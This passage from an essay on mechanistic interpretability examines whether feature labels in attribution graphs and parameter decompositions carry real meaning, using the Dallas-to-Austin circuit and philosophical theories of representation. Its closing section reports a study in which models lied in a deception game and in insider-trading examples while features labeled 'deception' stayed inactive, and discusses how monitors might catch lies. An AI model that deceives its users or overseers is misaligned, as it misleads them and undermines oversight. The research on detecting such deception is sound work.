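The swap is good evidence that the model's answer depends on an intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct path to the answer, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they have tried. Their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Even a successful graph leaves out a great deal. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares a public hand-labeled graph of the same example, made for a different model, with an automatic one. People had labeled 22 features, while 1,182 were influential enough to enter the comparison.

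### The circuit as strings and effects

We can now delete the labels and keep the rest.

| With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|
| The model works out that Dallas is in Texas. | On this text, group 2 is less active if we inhibit group 1. |
| It works out that the answer must be a capital. | If we inhibit group 4, the model's output is no longer on a certain list of tokens. |
| If we replace Texas with California, it names California's capital. | If we inhibit group 2 and activate the group that takes its place when the text contains "Oakland", the output changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". |

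This change doesn't affect any of the experimental results. Inhibiting a group has the same effect whatever we call it. The same is true of copying activity from one run into another, and of steering, which means pushing a group's activity up or down to change the output. *ADAG* (2026) gives figures for a similar circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It lists the model's most likely answers to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" after steering one group at a time.

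| Label of the steered group | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| state name bias | Austin 94.1%, The 2.8% |
| western state capitals | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4% |

Steering the first two groups changes the answer or makes it much less certain. Steering the last two has little effect, although "western state capitals" sounds as relevant to the question as any other label in the table. The graph contains many weak groups like these, with labels about other states and their capitals. We can tell which groups matter from the percentages, but not from the labels.

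However, the version without labels is less complete than our description of the half-adder, because an attribution graph covers only one text, while our description covered every combination of inputs. We could not even use the graph to calculate the output for that text without running the model, because it records how strongly one feature influenced another but not the rule that connects them. If we read group 2 as "Texas", we will expect it to be active when the text mentions Houston, and perhaps when the question is about the governor. The interventions on the Dallas text do not show whether it is, so the label adds a hypothesis about untested cases.

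Three kinds of claim do not survive:

- claims about what a feature is about, such as that group 2 represents Texas;
- claims that the model is mistaken about the world, for example about which state a city is in;
- claims about safety that rely on a label, such as that the model is lying because a "deception" feature is active.

A description in terms of strings can include the fact that the model outputs "Sacramento" but not that this answer is wrong, because the right answer depends on where Dallas is.

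### How well labels predict activity

If a label is a hypothesis about untested cases, we can test it by using it to predict when the feature will be active. Researchers usually write labels after training, from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works well on some texts may fail when the data change.

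*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two wrong labels. One feature was labeled as being about instructions for web development, but texts written to fit the label did not activate it. It responded instead to material about the programming language Dart. Another was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were hand-picked to show the advantages of a new labeling method, so they do not show how common such errors are.

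Most large tests use a language model as the judge. In one common test, the judge reads a label and a passage with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a judge can do well on this test without reading the label. The standard procedure cuts each positive example out of a longer text so that the feature's strongest activity falls in the middle. Chen examined 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The rule "answer yes if the middle word is marked" reached an accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing, while language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which words the tests had marked. When Chen assumed instead that the marks in the negative examples were in random positions, the rule scored 0.880, and its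 difference from the language models could have been due to chance. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the test than against the labels.

Chen then took passages from random places in ordinary text and asked models to predict a feature's activity word by word from its label. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

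| Model making the predictions | With the right labels | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| An open model with 8 billion parameters | 0.194 | 0.019 |

The labels contain information, since shuffling them removes nearly all of the correlation. But a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the models that make the predictions.

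People can do much better with well-chosen features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features from a system that retrieves medical texts and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their average ratings classified 27 of 30 passages correctly, with three misses and no false alarms. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the test shows how good the best labels are but is weak evidence about typical ones.

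In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label a feature from its direction in activation space, without looking at any example texts. In a strictly filtered sample, the best model agreed with the usual labels for 56.1% of features from an early layer. Near the end of the network, agreement was about 25%. These figures don't show which label is right when the two differ because, as Meng and colleagues point out, the usual labels are themselves inferences from examples.

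Predicting when a feature is active is also different from predicting what it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reviews evidence that labels based on a feature's inputs often fail causal tests, and that features with a clear pattern in their inputs rarely have a clear effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) suggests part of the reason. Some features carry much the same information in every context, while others do the same job across contexts but carry different information in each. A topic is a natural label for the first type but a misleading one for the second.

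Poor labels are not a serious problem for a mechanistic account of computing, because we can calculate a feature's activity exactly by running the network, even if the feature has no good label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes ways of testing whether features are interpretable without writing labels for them. But labels do matter to people who want to predict what a network will do before they run it.

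### Starting from the weights

The features in an attribution graph come from a replacement model, which may not compute the way the original network does. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the network's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). An earlier version, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), had worked on much simpler models.

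The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part has a direction v that it reads from and a direction u that it writes to. If v is (1, 1), u is (0, 2) and the incoming activations are (3, 1), the match with v is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, so the part adds 4 × (0, 2) = (0, 8) to the output. If the incoming activations are (2, −2), the match is 0 and the part adds nothing.

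There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the parts add up to the original weights, as few as possible matter for any one input, and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Under this last requirement, if two parts cancel each other out, the method counts both as in use, because we could remove both without any effect but not just one. The requirement also rules out giving every text in the training data its own part that produces the right output. Such a decomposition would reproduce the network's behavior without showing how the network works, much like the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

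About 10,000 parts ended up in use across the whole model, and about 205 of them mattered for a given token. Finding these parts did not require saying what any of them meant. Bushnaq and colleagues added labels later, partly by an automatic method, which missed that two parts respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text.

In one of Bushnaq and colleagues' examples, the model has to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six parts are enough to produce this prediction when everything else is switched off, and the same six also work for "The lady lost her crown". A researcher who avoided labels could report that these parts respond to "princess" and "lady" and raise the score of "her", while one who used labels could conclude that they carry the information that the person is female. But when the researchers chose which of the other parts to switch off so as to do the most damage,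 the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The version that takes such tests into account has 150 parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand all of them. The six parts for a similar sentence about a prince are less specific to one gender, since they also predict "his" in the sentence about the princess. This suggests that "his" is the default.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction to strongly raise the score of the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They admit they picked a case that suited the method, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave better results with fewer side effects. To make the edit, they had to know which strings activate the part and which direction belongs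 to the token "o", but they didn't need to know that ":o" looks surprised.

Parameter decomposition does not yet completely describe a computation either. Its reconstruction is only somewhat robust when the parts to remove are chosen to damage it, and it broke down when the researchers searched longer for such choices. The attribution graphs they built from the parts also have the same gap as the Dallas graph. But the method does let researchers look for the vehicles and operations first and think about meaning afterwards.

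### Harding's three criteria

If we do want to say that group 2 represents Texas, we need a test for representation. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from Jacqueline Harding's work. Inside a system that performs some task, a state R represents a property P only if:

1. *Information*: R carries information about P.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: R can misrepresent P.

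Group 2 seems to meet the criterion of information. It is active on the Dallas text, and a different group takes its place on the Oakland text. The evidence that the model uses the group is stronger, because the answer changed to "Sacramento" when Lindsey and colleagues swapped the groups. We can state both results without labels, as relations between strings, activity and outputs.

They don't tell us what P is, though. The group's activity correlates with the text being about Texas, but also with the text containing words that often occur near "Texas", and with "Austin" being a good answer to questions about capitals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a serious theory of representation has to explain how a state can have one determinate content when it is causally or statistically related to many things. The remaining criterion should help, because each candidate for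 P makes different cases count as errors.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate misrepresentation with the XNOR circuit, in which the variable B2 represents whether two faces have the same expression. If we set B2 to 0 when both faces are smiling, it seems to represent the faces as different, and the circuit gives a wrong answer. Similarly, we could say that during the swap the model represents Dallas as being in California. But the researchers caused this error. An error that a network makes on its own would be a better example.

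Consider an invented example. Michigan City is in Indiana, whose capital is Indianapolis. Suppose a network responds to "Michigan City" with the same group of features that it uses for Detroit, and names Lansing, the capital of Michigan. It is natural to say that the network has mistaken the state. But we can describe it in two ways:

| Description | Fits the network | Error on "Michigan City" |
|---|---|---|
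| The group represents that the city is in Michigan. | Almost always | Yes |
| The group responds to Detroit and other cities in Michigan, and also to Michigan City. | Always | No |

The second description is more accurate, but under it nothing the network does counts as an error. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that a network that almost implements a simple algorithm also implements a slightly different one perfectly, so we can speak of misrepresentation only if we give priority to the algorithm that fits less well. They suggest we might do so because the larger system treats the deviation as an error and tends to correct it, or because the simpler algorithm better predicts what the network will do next. If correcting the Michigan City answer left the network's other answers about geography unchanged, that would be some evidence that the first description is better.

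### False answers and faulty machines

Adding a memory fault to the same invented network shows that the false answer about Michigan City can arise without any miscomputation.

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works | Detroit: Lansing | Michigan City: Lansing |
| A memory fault changes an activation | Michigan City: Indianapolis, by luck | Detroit: Boston |

In the top row, the computer carries out every multiplication and addition that the weights specify. In the bottom row, a fault prevents this, though it happens to produce a true answer about Michigan City. Filling in the rows only requires knowing what the hardware is supposed to do with the network's numbers, while filling in the columns requires knowing where the cities are and which ones the words refer to. If a resident of Dallas, Oregon, typed the sentence about Dallas, the answer "Austin" would be false,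 even with the same string and computation.

This gives a standard of correct computation for the computer that runs the network, but not for the network's circuits, because the computer would run any other weights just as faithfully. A circuit can miscompute only if it has a function of its own.

### What a trained circuit is for

Nobody designed the group of features that responds to "Michigan City", so if it has a teleological function, the most obvious source is training. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that functions come from a history of selection, and training is somewhat similar. It changes the weights to reduce error on the training texts, so many weights have their values because of their effects. If a circuit is there because it helped the model predict "Lansing" after questions about Detroit, then helping to predict such words is a plausible candidate for its function.

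Natural selection works on many individuals that have offspring, but training adjusts a single set of weights a little at a time. This difference seems less important than a second one, because what matters for the theory is that a part is there because of what it did, and this can be true without offspring. The second difference is that training can leave behind parts that contribute nothing. These parts would have no function on this theory, so researchers can't assume that every circuit they find has a function.

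A more serious problem is that training may provide the wrong function. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of texts that people have written. If most texts about a city repeat a common mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it too. The circuit responsible would then be performing its function while giving a false answer. So a function that comes from training seems to define miscomputation in terms of strings, not directly in terms of the world.

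Someone who holds a teleosemantic theory, on which function helps to determine content, can reply that this describes the function too narrowly. Perhaps the Michigan group helped with prediction *because* it was active when the text was about a place in Michigan. Being active in just those cases would then be part of its function, and the network would misrepresent Michigan City by responding to it as a place in Michigan. Biologists usually describe functions this way, as with the pancreas and blood sugar. But the training texts could also support the explanation that the group helped because it was active near certain words. Most of the time the two explanations predict the same activity. It is hard to see what in the history of training could decide between them, apart from how the group behaves in cases like Michigan City, where their predictions differ.

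*The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends looking at a state's consumers, the later parts of the network that use it, which helps to exclude some candidates for its content. If later parts use the Texas group to answer questions about capitals, governors and neighboring states, its content can't be "Austin is the next word". Lindsey and colleagues' swap doesn't test whether they do, since the question is still about the capital.

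Piccinini's own theory ties an artifact's function to people's goals, which leads to a different standard. People who ask a language model about capitals want true answers, so by this standard the network fails on Michigan City even if its training texts were full of errors. But the standard applies to the product as a whole, so this failure is more like that of the programmer who writes "subtract" instead of "add". It does not follow that a particular group of features inside the network has the function of tracking Michigan. And because people state their goal in words that refer to states and cities, the resulting function is no longer free of meaning.

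### Generalizations about meaning

A string description may leave out patterns that we want to explain, even if it covers everything that happens in the network. This is the strongest argument for taking labels seriously, and it extends Rescorla's point that scientists often have no content-free description as general as the one that refers to content.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests an automatic labeling method on 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. In 97 cases the method found a group of features for the right state or country. In two others it missed features that were present, and in one the features were absent from the simplified graph. If we know what the features mean, we can say in one sentence that the network activates features for the place that contains a city before it names that place's capital.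 Without their meanings, we would have to list 100 cities, 100 groups of features and the tokens that each group favors. We could not use that list to predict the next case, since a new city's name may have nothing in common with the names already on it.

A mechanist can answer part of this argument by pointing out that the list is not the only alternative to a label. The network's weights are a finite rule that covers every possible text, including those with new cities, and the features that respond to Dallas and Houston belong together because the network processes them in the same way. We can also describe the circuit abstractly, as a process that looks up one item and then uses the result to look up another. This description applies to all 100 questions and doesn't mention states or countries.

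But neither description gives us everything the sentence about meanings does. The weights are too complicated for people to follow as an explanation, and we can't work out from "two lookups" which intermediate result to expect for a new city. If we know that Tucson is in Arizona, we can predict, before running the network, how to change its answer about Tucson. So content helps us explain and predict, and no one has a good substitute for it in that role. This doesn't settle whether content also makes the process the computation it is. The mechanist can treat the one-sentence summary as a true description of a computation that we could also identify by its vehicles and operations. A follower of Rescorla will ask why identifying it by vehicles and operations should come first when that explains so much less.

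One answer is Coelho Mollo's proposal to settle the computation first. For the Dallas circuit, that would mean starting with the groups and their effects on one another, and only then asking what each group tracks in the world and how later groups use it. This order would keep a label such as "western state capitals" out of the explanation of an answer that hardly depends on that group. It also avoids the circle that threatens the semantic view. Lindsey and colleagues work in the opposite order, labeling features before they intervene, and they have a good reason to do so because a label chosen in advance can't be adjusted to fit the result.

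The proposal depends on some initial content, or some other connection to the world. Geiger and colleagues can derive what B2 represents from its place in the XNOR circuit because they assume the inputs already represent shapes and faces. In a language model, the inputs are tokens that mean something to the people who wrote the texts. If "Dallas" refers to a city only because people use it that way, the content of group 2 depends on people too, even if its place in the computation doesn't. The causal roles may also be too few to determine a single content. Given only the one swap, group 2 could represent Texas or merely an intermediate step toward "Austin".

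Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that interpretability researchers often confuse vehicles with contents. "Feature" sometimes means a direction in a network's activations, which is a vehicle, and sometimes a property such as being a curve or being about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a content. Separating the two senses lets researchers ask which contents a network represents and, independently, which vehicles carry them. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and they recommend judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. A researcher could then use labels for one purpose and strings for another. Their recommendation fits badly with the idea that the vehicles provide one basic description, but a mechanist could accept it as advice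 about research and still hold that the causal facts limit which divisions will work.

### When the label is "deception"

Labels matter most when people rely on them to decide whether a system is safe. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested automatic labels for features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of features for Google's Gemma models, using a game that gives models a reason to lie and some examples about insider trading. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech", among others, were inactive in most of the examples, although the models were plainly lying in the transcripts. Only a feature labeled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

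One explanation is that these features respond to texts *about* deception. A novel about a betrayal could activate such a feature while the model summarizes the book honestly. The label could then correctly describe the texts that activate the feature without showing whether the model is deceiving anyone. To show that a feature is involved in lying, researchers would have to find that it is active when the model lies and that changing it changes how often the model lies.

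We can state much of this without giving the network's internal states any content. Suppose that when we suppress a certain group of features, readers judge fewer of the model's answers to be false. This result depends on what the answers mean to the readers but not on what the features represent. It isn't yet a result about deception, because a model can say something false by mistake. A statement is a lie only if the speaker takes it to be false, or at least doesn't believe it. So to say that a model is lying, we have to attribute something like a belief to it. Williams and colleagues list as an open problem whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires. Chalmers, who leaves content out of his account of implementation, has argued since 2025 for what he calls propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as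 beliefs and desires. He considers the two positions compatible because a theory of what makes something a computation need not cover everything we want to know about a system that computes.

A monitoring system could still be useful while these questions are open. If the activity of a group of features reliably comes before answers that people later find to be lies, the monitor can raise an alarm whatever the group represents. The inactive "deception" features show that researchers would have to check that the connection holds for new kinds of lies, by comparing activity with transcripts.
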